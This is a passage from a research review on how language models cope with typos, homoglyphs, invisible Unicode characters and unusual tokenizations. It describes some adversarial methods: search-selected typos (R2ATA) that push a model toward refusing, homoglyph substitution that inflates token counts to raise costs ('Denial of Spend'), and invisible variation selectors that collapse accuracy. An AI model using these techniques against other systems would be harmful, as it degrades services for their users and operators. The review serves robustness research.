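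Hu and colleagues trace the losses to the tokenizer. For 18 kinds of edit, including several that imitate speech, they ran each clean and edited question through the tested model's own tokenizer and measured the share of original tokens that survived. This share had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. Losing the original tokens therefore seems to matter much more than gaining new ones.

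This is good evidence that token damage predicts harm, but weaker evidence that it causes it. Edits that destroy many tokens often remove or rearrange information as well. Token survival also can't easily explain why some typos do more harm than others. "Papper" probably breaks the token for "paper" just as "paoer" does, yet doubled letters did less than a third as much harm as neighbouring-key errors. How easily a model can recover the word from its fragments probably matters too.

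Letting the model reason before it answers also helps. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with this "thinking" mode off and then on. Thinking reduced the loss from neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8 and removed the loss from random letters. This is a single small experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that the model can repair broken words if it has time to reason.

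### Typos, dictation and second-language English

Typing errors often reduce accuracy less than other ordinary changes to a question. Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions as people might say them aloud, with false starts and words like "um", and then tidy the transcripts as dictation software might. These spoken versions lowered accuracy by 9.7% on average, compared with 3.0% for typing errors.

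Much of that gap comes from one rewrite, which compressed the transcript into a short textbook-style question. It lowered accuracy by 24.1%, and without it the average loss for spoken versions is 6.8%. According to an automatic judge, only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning. On those questions, the loss was 14.9%. Spoken versions scored six or seven points lower than mistyped ones in maths and programming, but there was no clear difference on the multiple-choice tests.

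Liu and colleagues combined typos with grammar and word choices meant to resemble those of people writing English as a second language. Their software applied rules for speakers of eight languages, such as leaving out articles and changing the word order. Without typos, these changes lowered GPT-5.2's score on GSM8K from 96.8% to between 71.7% (Arabic) and 87.4% (French).

When people checked a sample of the prompts rewritten under these rules, only 60% to 73% kept the original meaning and key information, depending on the language. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how GPT-5.2 treats real second-language writers, whose questions usually still make sense.

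The Arabic-style rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.1 points, and typos at the 70% rate lowered it by 5.8. Together, they lowered it by 32.2 points, slightly more than the sum of 30.9. Across all models and settings, the combined loss on GSM8K was close to the sum of the separate losses. On MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was slightly smaller than the sum on average. On AlpacaFarm, where an automatic judge compares two answers, it was slightly larger. An evaluator who expects users to make both kinds of change should test them together.

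### An extra character after every character

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tried much heavier damage as a way to stop people from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted one, two or three variation selectors after every character in the question. These are invisible Unicode characters that normally set the style of the character before them. Like other invisible characters, they break up words, so "the" becomes six tokens if one selector follows each letter.

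The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models.

| Model | Clean | One after each character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

All four models solved over 93% of the clean problems, so clean scores don't predict these differences. Model size doesn't explain them either, since the Llama model is larger than Qwen3-30B.

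Invisible characters hurt large models much more than splitting words into letters did. Zhuo and colleagues also gave the models clean text with each character as a separate token. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3%, and Qwen3-30B without thinking scored 91.4%, down from 94.1%. With one invisible character added after each letter, Qwen3-30B's score without thinking fell to 43.4%. Splitting alone did hurt very small models, lowering Qwen3-0.6B's score from 58.9% to 24.0%.

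The tokenizer still affected the result in one case. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter A after every character, Qwen3-30B scored only 3.2%, lower than its score with two As after every character. The tokenizer had often merged the single As with neighbouring letters, which hid the original spelling. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, the odd result disappeared.

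Irregular noise lowered scores more than regular noise did. When the number of selectors after each character varied randomly from zero to two, still averaging one, Qwen3-30B's score with thinking turned off fell from 43.4% to 25.8%. Longer questions also made the task harder. The same model scored only 5.2% when the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and inserted one selector after every character.

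Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the question before solving it. Its final answer was right 93% of the time when this version was correct, but only 28% of the time when it contained mistakes. With thinking turned off, telling the model to remove the noise raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one example of a cleaned-up question raised it to 78.8%. In the MulTypo experiments, extra examples didn't help, perhaps because they showed how to do the task but not how to repair the text.

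### The evidence on homoglyphs

The most encouraging homoglyph result comes from a blog post by paultendo, *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*. It describes a test of four models on three types of document, with eight kinds of substitution and more than 130 requests. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every document correctly, even with 57% of the characters replaced. They never left out a clause or reversed its meaning.

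Replacing 57% of the characters in a 95-line contract with homoglyphs increased its length from 881 tokens to 4,567. Since AI companies charge by the token, processing the altered contract would cost about five times as much. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo calls deliberately raising costs this way "Denial of Spend".

This test is much weaker evidence than the typo studies. Even if the models had answered 130 independent questions correctly, their true failure rate could still be about 2%. Repeated requests about a few documents aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater. The post doesn't name the other two models, and its author promotes a tool for removing homoglyphs. Contracts may also be an easy case, because their standard phrases help a model guess damaged words.

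Wu and colleagues found the opposite in a reward model, which did little better than guessing on text with homoglyphs. That model was older and probably weaker than GPT-5.2, and it was judging answers rather than interpreting a contract. The number of replaced characters is also unknown, so these two tests can't show whether the model, the task or the number of replacements explains the difference.

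Other homoglyph research often measures something else, such as how well language models restore disguised text. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu use models to restore such text, for example by blanking out the non-Latin characters and asking the model to fill the gaps. Success suggests the model can recover the words, but it doesn't show how well the model would answer questions about the disguised text without this restoration step.

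By comparison, Hu and colleagues alone scored about 550,000 answers, many of them to mistyped questions. Researchers have measured how the effect of typos varies with error rate, type of error, language and model size. None of these homoglyph studies measured a comparable range of factors, so it is too early to say how well models handle homoglyphs in general.

### Why the results differ

Whether edits are random or found by search can matter more than how many there are. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a test called R2ATA from typos that a program selected to be harmful. The program finds words that strongly influence the model's output, tries many typos in them, and keeps the one that makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" most likely. It repeats this for each further edit.

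One typo chosen by search lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, about as much as four random typos, which lowered it to 39.2%. Four typos chosen by search lowered it to 27.1%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%.

When Gan and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions with typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B, eight edits lowered its score only from 88% to 81%. A search aimed at GPT-4 could have found typos that lowered its score further.

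Newer studies suggest that ordinary typos are less of a problem than they were in 2024. Chai and colleagues found that character noise lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, regardless of size. Models in the later typo tests still lose accuracy, but the losses can be very small. A typical GSM8K problem has 40 to 50 words, so MulTypo's 10% rate means four or five typos. At that rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.1 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.3, while Mistral-7B lost 4.5 points with four random edits. The comparison is inexact because the typo generators differed.

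The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The small losses for GPT-5.2 may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary typos on current leading models, but confirming this would require a new test.

Studies disagree on whether typos harm maths most. The MulTypo researchers found that they do, but Hu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by about as much on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, as on GSM8K, a maths test (4.1 and 4.2 points). Scores fell by only 1.5 points on HumanEval, a coding test, perhaps because the researchers left the program's name and worked examples intact. Memorised questions may also account for some of the loss on GSM8K, because the same errors lowered scores by only 2.7 points on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style. However,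 the difference between the GSM8K and GSM1k losses is small compared with the variation between models and runs.

Typos can lower scores more on tasks that depend on an exact string. At the 70% typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost about one point on AlpacaFarm and six on GSM8K, but 25 on IFEval, where its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. IFEval uses a program to check whether a reply follows precise instructions, such as including a certain keyword. If a typo changes the keyword in the prompt, a model that copies the misspelled word will fail the check.

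A study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, cited by paultendo, tested FinBERT, a small language model for financial text. When news headlines contained homoglyphs (look-alike characters), FinBERT failed to match 99.1% of the headlines to the right company's stock symbol. A model may understand a sentence about "Аpple" with a Cyrillic А, but a program that looks up the company by its exact name will find nothing.

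## Experiments that isolate the tokenizer

Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model lost 8% of its score when English questions contained typos, look-alike characters and similar noise. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a model of nearly the same design with the same tokenizer, and it lost 15%. The main difference is that Meta trained its model for much longer and on different data. If training can nearly halve the drop while the tokenizer stays the same, comparing two released models can't show which tokenizer handles misspellings better.

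Researchers can isolate the tokenizer's effect in two ways. They can train several models that are identical except for the tokenizer, or give one trained model the same text split into different tokens.

### One recipe, fourteen tokenizers

An early example of the first approach is MambaByte, a 2024 model that reads bytes. Its developers compared it with a subword version of the same architecture, Mamba, and found that corrupting the text harmed the byte version's predictions less. They tested only one subword tokenizer, so they couldn't tell how subword tokenizers differ.

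Altıntaş and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained fourteen models, each with a different ready-made tokenizer. The models all have the same architecture, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Each was trained for 100,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

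A model's parameters start as random numbers, and a lucky start can improve the result. To give every model the same start, the researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and assigned each entry an initial embedding. If two tokenizers both have a token for "cat", their models start with the same embedding for it. The models still differ in total size, because a vocabulary of 256,000 entries adds hundreds of millions of parameters to the embedding tables, while ByT5's 259 entries add almost none.

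The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions by hand, with typos, homoglyphs, missing spaces, dialect words, emojis and many other changes. Including two smaller sets of maths and science questions, the test has 4,941 items.

### Results for typos, homoglyphs and styled letters

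The table shows the relative drops for three kinds of edit to English questions, then the average over all kinds of edit in all five languages. Each row is named after a tokenizer and gives results for the new model trained with it, not the well-known model of the same name. The counts of correct answers out of 40 are calculated from the published accuracies and drops.

| Tokenizer | Correct answers, clean → homoglyph | Homoglyph drop | Keyboard typo drop | Styled letter drop | Average drop, all edits |
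|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 35 → 32 | 9% | 22% | 60% | 17% |
| XGLM | 38 → 37 | 3% | 18% | 9% | 22% |
| BLOOM | 40 → 35 | 12% | 22% | 63% | 22% |
| ByT5 | 36 → 34 | 6% | 19% | 58% | 22% |
| Comma | 38 → 36 | 5% | 5% | 67% | 22% |
| mBERT | 37 → 34 | 8% | 24% | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 37 → 32 | 14% | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 38 → 33 | 13% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Phi-3 | 38 → 37 | 3% | 15% | 62% | 25% |
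| Gemma-2 | 39 → 33 | 15% | 17% | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 | 38 → 34 | 11% | 20% | 63% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2 | 40 → 35 | 12% | 12% | 67% | 26% |
| Aya | 39 → 28 | 28% | 15% | 63% | 26% |
| Tekken | 38 → 33 | 13% | 23% | 62% | 27% |
| Mean | | 11% | 18% | 59% | 24% |

Keyboard typos did more harm than homoglyphs on average, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse in a reward model. People made the edits by hand, so the difference may come from how many letters they changed in each version.

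The homoglyph ranking rests on very few answers. Seven of the models lost four questions or fewer. Under McNemar's test, four losses and no gains would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so these models show no clear harm from homoglyphs. Aya's loss of 11 questions is much better evidence of harm, but its tokenizer doesn't obviously explain the loss. GPT-2's tokenizer splits text into words by the same rules as Aya's, and BLOOM's has a vocabulary of almost the same size, yet the models trained with them lost only five questions each.

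The typo results also vary with the kind of typo. Comma had by far the smallest drop for keyboard typos but one of the largest, 20%, for other typos such as "doctro" for "doctor". A tokenizer that made misspellings easier to handle would probably help with both.

Styled letters, including fullwidth letters, script letters, circled letters and superscripts, produced the only large and consistent difference between models. XGLM lost 9% on average, while every other model lost at least 58%, because XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns most of these characters back into ordinary ones. XGLM has no such advantage on changes that NFKC does not remove. It lost 63% on text with added accents and 87% on upside-down text, compared with an average of 60% for each.

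NFKC should have prevented any loss on fullwidth letters, but XGLM lost 7%, so something other than the letters must have changed. The styled versions may cover only some of the questions. Altıntaş and colleagues may also have styled the answer options in some cases, which would affect the scores because styling changes the options' length in bytes and the scoring method divides by that length.

### Why ByT5 and TokenMonster did well

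Altıntaş and colleagues describe ByT5 and TokenMonster as substantially more robust than standard subword tokenizers. For ByT5, the explanation is that the letters around an edit keep their tokens, which seems to help most in languages with long, heavily inflected words. Keyboard typos in Turkish reduced ByT5's performance by 13%, compared with 24% on average. In English, its drop from keyboard typos was slightly larger than average, and its overall average was no better than those of XGLM, BLOOM and Comma.

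TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, which is more surprising because it has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. Its algorithm looks ahead before choosing a token and can revise an earlier choice. It also represents a word in fewer ways, because it treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for these two versions, and Gemma-2's has more for capitalised forms, so the model has to learn the word several times. The researchers speculate that TokenMonster's consistency makes the model more robust, but they didn't test a version of TokenMonster without it.

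TokenMonster did worse than average on keyboard typos, so its lead comes from other edits. Science notation lowered its score by 10%, compared with an average drop of 28%, and changes to word forms in other languages raised its score by 7%.

TokenMonster's clean score was also the lowest of the fourteen, at 76% compared with an average of 84%. Multiplying each clean score by the share that remained after the edits suggests that TokenMonster answered about 63% of the edited questions correctly and the average model about 64%. The estimate is rough because the two averages weight the languages differently, but it suggests that choosing TokenMonster for messy text would bring no benefit. The same thing happens with homoglyphs in English, where Llama-3.2's relative drop was twice ByT5's but it still answered one more question correctly.

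Another experiment shows even more clearly that drops alone can mislead. The researchers used a method to convert their Gemma-2 model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. The average drop fell from 26% to 17%, equal to TokenMonster's. But the clean score fell from 86% to 65%, so the converted model was worse on both clean and edited text. The drop for English noise stayed at 16%.

### Text, random seeds and model size

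Because the tokenizers split text differently, training every model on the same number of tokens meant training them on different amounts of text. A ByT5 token is one byte, so the ByT5 model trained on 100 GB. The TokenMonster model trained on 216 GB, the Llama-3.2 model on 452 GB and the Gemma-2 model on 471 GB. The two models trained on the least text also had the lowest scores on clean text, so their scores had less room to fall.

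Altıntaş and colleagues could not train ByT5 and Llama-3.2 on the same amount of text for the same number of steps. Matching the text would have required about 4.5 times as many steps for ByT5, and the extra steps could themselves have improved the model. So, as a check, they trained four models on the same text for different numbers of steps.

| Tokenizer | Steps with equal text | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text |
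|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 100,000 | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma-2 | 95,584 | 26% | 24% |
| Comma | 161,938 | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen-3 | 109,564 | 26% | 25% |

The researchers conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain the differences in robustness. The drops stayed about the same size, but the ranking changed. Comma began with a four-point lead and ended level with Gemma-2. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two models for which unequal text matters most.

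Llama-3.2's drop changed by three points even though its amount of text and number of steps were essentially unchanged, which gives a rough idea of how much these results vary by chance. The researchers also trained the Llama-3.2 model from three different random starts and got average drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. Nine of the fourteen tokenizers have averages within that range, and only TokenMonster's is far outside it. Most of the pairwise differences passed the researchers' significance tests, but those tests compare one trained model with another and don't show whether a new random start would reverse the result.

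The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. Selecting questions that most of the models had answered correctly probably inflated some clean scores slightly, because some of those answers may have been lucky. The questions are also very easy. A model that knows the capital of France well may give it correctly despite a typo in the prompt, but fail on a harder question with the same typo.

The researchers also tested whether size matters by training the Llama-3.2 design with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters.

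| Edits | 300 million | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English noise (typos, homoglyphs, missing spaces) | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Noise in other languages | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| Unicode styling | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| Average of all edits | 26% | 26% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size or training. This is convincing for styled text, which stayed just as hard for the largest model, but not for typos and homoglyphs, where the largest model's performance drop was less than half the smallest's. Longer training also seems to help with noise. Across 20 released models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, noise in English text caused an average drop of 6%, compared with 15% for the fourteen experimental models. For Unicode styling, the drops were 46% and 53%.

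Released models that read bytes weren't always robust either. Bolmo-1B, which groups bytes into larger units by a method it learns in training, lost 23% to English noise, more than any of the fourteen. BLT-1B, a similar model, lost only 6%.

### The same text in different tokens

Training each of the fourteen models took three to five days on eight high-end processors, which is why they are small. The second approach needs no training, so researchers can apply it to any model that accepts token IDs directly. It works because a word can usually be built from a vocabulary's tokens in several ways. If a tokenizer has the tokens "cat", "ca", "at", "c", "a" and "t", it will normally encode the word as [cat], but [ca, t], [c, at] and [c, a, t] decode to the same text. These alternatives are called non-canonical tokenizations. Because no letter has changed, any change in the model's answers must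 come from the segmentation.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They split the prompts either into random tokens, always more finely than usual, or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal score the models kept on average, and their accuracy on GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Average kept, random split | Average kept, characters | GSM8K: normal → random → characters |
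|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% → 81.2% → 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% → 70.3% → 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% → 50.8% → 38.1% |

Qwen's result is remarkable because its training contained almost no text in this form. A model that knew words only as whole tokens would have failed completely. But Qwen did best of the three models, and the weaker models' scores are inflated by points earned from guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, OLMo-2 kept 43% of its score with single characters but only about 19% of its margin above the score expected from guessing.

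Finer splits generally did more harm, but a different split helped in a few tasks. Llama-3.1 counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time with single characters and 66.5% with normal tokens. It also added and subtracted ten-digit numbers far more accurately when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left (70.2% compared with 36.5%). A model therefore doesn't always do best with its usual tokens, even though it has trained only on them.

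### What instruction tuning changes

Zheng and colleagues traced this robustness to instruction tuning. They gave open-ended requests, split into single characters, to OLMo-2 and Llama models from different stages of training. Base models replied with garbled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At most 32% of their words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the replies were mostly fluent.

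The researchers then tuned a small Llama model in several ways to find out which part mattered. Tuning worked with both the usual chat format and a plain "Question" and "Answer" format. When they joined the request and reply without a separator, the share of common words fell from 79% to 7%. It also stayed low when they kept the chat format but replaced the requests and replies with two halves of a continuous text. The model apparently has to learn that the reply is a separate piece of writing and needn't resemble the request.

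Two more tests suggest why. Both the base and the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, both did little better than guessing at which was misspelled. Base models therefore seem to recognise oddly split words but treat them as misspelled, and they continue the text in the same style. Tuned models make the same mistake but answer normally.

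This doesn't necessarily contradict the MulTypo researchers' suggestion that tuning may make models more fragile, because the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured whether the reply was fluent and useful, and base models fail that test because they imitate the apparent errors. The MulTypo researchers mostly measured whether the answer was correct. A base model that recognises the words can still choose the right option, so tuning has less to fix. The studies also edited the text differently. Tuning may teach a model to ignore the style of a request, but it can't restore a letter that a typo has removed.

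The released models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested include four pairs of base and tuned versions, with one to eight billion parameters. In all four pairs, English noise lowered the tuned version's accuracy by one or two percentage points more than the base version's. So tuning probably makes little difference to how much noise lowers multiple-choice accuracy.

### How much of a typo's damage is fragmentation

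Splitting clean text also lets researchers estimate how much of a typo's effect comes from broken tokens. Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, and their scores on clean text were almost the same (87.3% and 87.2%). In Zheng and colleagues' test, splitting the whole prompt into single characters lowered the score by 8.5 points. That is about as much as Liu and colleagues found when MulTypo put typos in 40% of the words (8.2 points), but far less than when it put them in 70% (19.1 points).

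Splitting every word into letters fragments text at least as much as any typo can, so fragmentation alone probably explains less than half of the loss at the 70% rate. Missing and wrong letters are the most likely cause of the rest, although Liu and colleagues' limit of 100 tokens per answer may have contributed. At lower rates, fragmentation could still be the main cause.

The result was different for OLMo-2. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* compared typos with non-canonical tokenizations of the same prompts, using the 7B instruction-tuned version. In one version of each problem, the researchers split between 20% and 100% of the tokens in unusual ways. In the other, they put one typo in each of a similar share of the tokens, either a neighbouring key or a doubled letter. On the HumanEval programming problems, the model failed more often when correctly spelled words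 were split unusually than when the prompt contained typos.

Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design. The typos affected only the plain-English description inside each program, and the unusual splits lengthened the prompts more than the typos did. But typos also did less harm on GSM8K, where they could fall anywhere in the problem. The main score there was pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rewards variety as well as accuracy. The researchers think typos add useful variety by changing the wording. A simpler explanation is that OLMo-2 is unusually bad at reading fragments, as it was in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, while ordinary typos often leave enough of a word intact.

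The same paper tracked OLMo-2 through training and found that its ability to recognise oddly split text developed gradually during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers tested this by giving the model a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in normal ones. If the model can't read the first copy, the second will be as hard to predict as new text. In the finished model, the average loss per token (the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it) fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to 0.06 with it, so the model could read the fragments almost perfectly.

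Instruction tuning sharply raised success on programming problems with both unusual and normal tokens. This fits the finding that base models understand fragments before they can respond to them properly. But although the model read the fragments almost perfectly, it still failed more problems when their tokens were unusual. Apparently, the model can recognise a word from its fragments without being able to use them as well as the usual token.

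### Languages other than English

Models handle non-canonical tokenization worse in other languages than in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks. They retokenized the whole prompt, including the answer options. The table shows the average relative drops in performance.

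| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, the same Llama model lost about 12% with random splits and 21% with single characters, roughly half its losses in the study by Ghosh and Jyothi. The two studies used different tasks, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found English more stable than most other languages. Performance fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian than in English even for Qwen, the model least affected by single-character splits.

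Fragmented text contains more tokens, so the models might be struggling with longer prompts. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by using only alternative splits within 5% of the normal length, and most of the loss remained. The position of the cuts therefore matters in itself. Measuring fragmentation by counting tokens can miss this, because two edits that produce the same number of tokens can do different amounts of harm.

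English questions whose normal tokens were already more fragmented were also more likely to be answered wrongly after a random split. This is a correlation, and questions with rare words may be harder for other reasons. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the amount of training text in each language.

Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali out of their main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits it almost into single characters, leaving little to break up. Yet in the MulTypo tests, typos lowered the Qwen models' performance more than three times as much in Bengali as in English. Extra fragmentation can't explain most of that larger drop. A likelier reason is that the models are weaker in Bengali and worse at predicting a damaged word from its context.

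Training on unusual tokens helped only slightly. Ghosh and Jyothi tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions. Their most successful version trained on 30 copies of each question, most of them split in different ways. Its average accuracy on randomly split questions across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But training on 30 identical copies with normal tokens raised it to 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. The best version also did better on normal text, and its relative drop from normal to randomly split text hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%.

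### The two effects of a homoglyph

A homoglyph causes the tokenizer to break up a word and also puts an unfamiliar character in it. Comparing models trained with different tokenizers measures the two effects together. This is enough for choosing a tokenizer, but it can't show which feature causes the difference, because ready-made tokenizers differ in vocabulary, normalization and text-splitting rules at once.

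The result also depends on which languages the models have learned. None of the five languages in the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so the training data contained Cyrillic letters only in stray passages. When a tokenizer had a separate entry for Cyrillic а, training barely changed that entry's embedding. A model trained on plenty of Russian would have a much better embedding for the letter, which might help it recognise the disguised word or might lead it to treat the word as Russian. The small homoglyph drops in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to what the same tokenizers would do in a large multilingual model.

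Retokenizing clean text measures only the first effect. It can test how well a model reads "cat" as c, a, t, but not how well it reads a Cyrillic letter, because no split of the ordinary word contains one. An evaluator can still use it as a control by testing three versions of each question. The table shows these versions for one word, using a tokenizer with a single token for the Cyrillic а. The accuracies are invented.

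| Version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, normal tokens | cat | 85% |
| Ordinary word, forced split | c, a, t | 80% |
| Word with Cyrillic а | c, а, t | 62% |

The second and third versions have the same number of tokens, split in the same places. In this example, fragmentation accounts for 5 of the 23 points lost, and the unfamiliar character for the other 18. Zhuo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with invisible characters instead of homoglyphs. Splitting the clean text harmed Qwen3-30B much less than adding those characters did. If homoglyphs behave the same way, most of their harm in strong models comes from the unfamiliar characters, not the broken words. But invisible characters also double the number of characters in the text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

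The control doesn't work equally well for every tokenizer. If the tokenizer has no token for the Cyrillic а, the disguised word has four tokens, which no split of the ordinary word can match. If the tokenizer replaces the whole word with an unknown token, there is nothing to compare. The method also requires control over the token IDs, so it can't be used on commercial models whose providers accept only text.

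The fourteen models of Altıntaş and colleagues are public, so an evaluator could run all three versions on each of them. This would show whether Aya's large homoglyph drop comes from how its tokenizer splits the words or from poorly trained embeddings for the look-alike letters. The experiment would need many more than 40 questions.

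## When a borrowed tokenizer exaggerates or hides a drop

Altıntaş and colleagues trained their fourteen models with ready-made tokenizers, and homoglyphs still lowered the models' scores by only 11% on average, so borrowing a tokenizer isn't automatically harmful. A model that trains from the start with a borrowed tokenizer learns an embedding for every token that appears often enough in its training text, just as it would with its own tokenizer. Problems come from tokens that the model rarely or never saw in training.

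The number of such tokens depends on the kind of borrowing. A tokenizer "not designed for" a model may be one that developers built from different text or for a different training objective, or a replacement that someone installed after training.

### Different text, a different objective or a late replacement

Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer when they train a new model on their own text, as they did for OPT, MPT-7B-8k and Pythia. The tokenizer fits the new model better when the two were trained on similar text. Pythia's tokenizer, which came from GPT-NeoX, fits well because both it and Pythia were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

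Some tokenizers are only partly borrowed. Qwen and Llama 3 both use extended versions of a tokenizer that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. One of them, LLaDA, uses Llama 3's tokenizer, and Yadav and colleagues warn that this could have exaggerated its performance drop on homoglyphs. Changing the training objective doesn't change how the tokenizer splits a word, so it can affect the drop only by changing what the model learns about the pieces.

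Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is riskier, because the new vocabulary contains tokens that the model has never trained on. Developers do it to shorten text in languages that the old tokenizer splits too finely. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TokAlign++*, replaced Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries with Gemma's 256,000 as follows:

1. Tokens that appear in both vocabularies keep their old embeddings.
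2. For every other token, a program finds the most similar token in the old vocabulary and copies its embedding. It judges similarity from the company that tokens keep in a large sample of text, or from the original model's internal response to them.
3. In a short tuning run, the developers first train only the embeddings and the output layer, then the whole model.

They measured the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia, average perplexity over 15 languages rose from 7.0 to 78.4 after the swap, then fell to 5.7 after 1,000 tuning steps. The average ended up better than before the swap because the tuning text was multilingual and Pythia had learned mostly English, but perplexity in English rose from 13.1 to 14.6. With English tuning text, the models kept about 98% of their performance on reading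 and common-sense tests.

These results don't show that the model can handle look-alike characters. The 1,000 steps covered about two billion tokens, enough to train the common tokens many times but the rarest hardly at all, and perplexity and ordinary tests mostly measure the common tokens. A test of a model with a replaced vocabulary should also run the same edits on the original model, since a larger drop after the swap would suggest that the new tokens caused the difference.

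### Tokens the model has barely seen

A tokenizer and its model are usually trained on different text, even when one company makes both. A string common in the tokenizer's training text can get its own token but rarely appear in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username in GPT-2's vocabulary. A model that receives an under-trained token may produce garbled or unrelated text.

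Land and Bartolo found these under-trained tokens by looking at the embeddings. In many models, training gradually shrinks any embedding that the text doesn't use, so an unusually small one suggests an under-trained token. Where a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, they instead looked for embeddings that resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

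The table compares models that share a tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Suspects tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |

OLMo uses the same tokenizer as Pythia but has nearly thirteen times as many under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo think the main reason is that the models with borrowed tokenizers were trained on text less like the tokenizer's own training text. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern appears with both tokenizers.

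Even a tokenizer made for the model can contain faulty tokens. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed faulty tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although they share a vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes have only about a third of their faulty tokens in common. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a list of faulty tokens from another model, even one from the same family.

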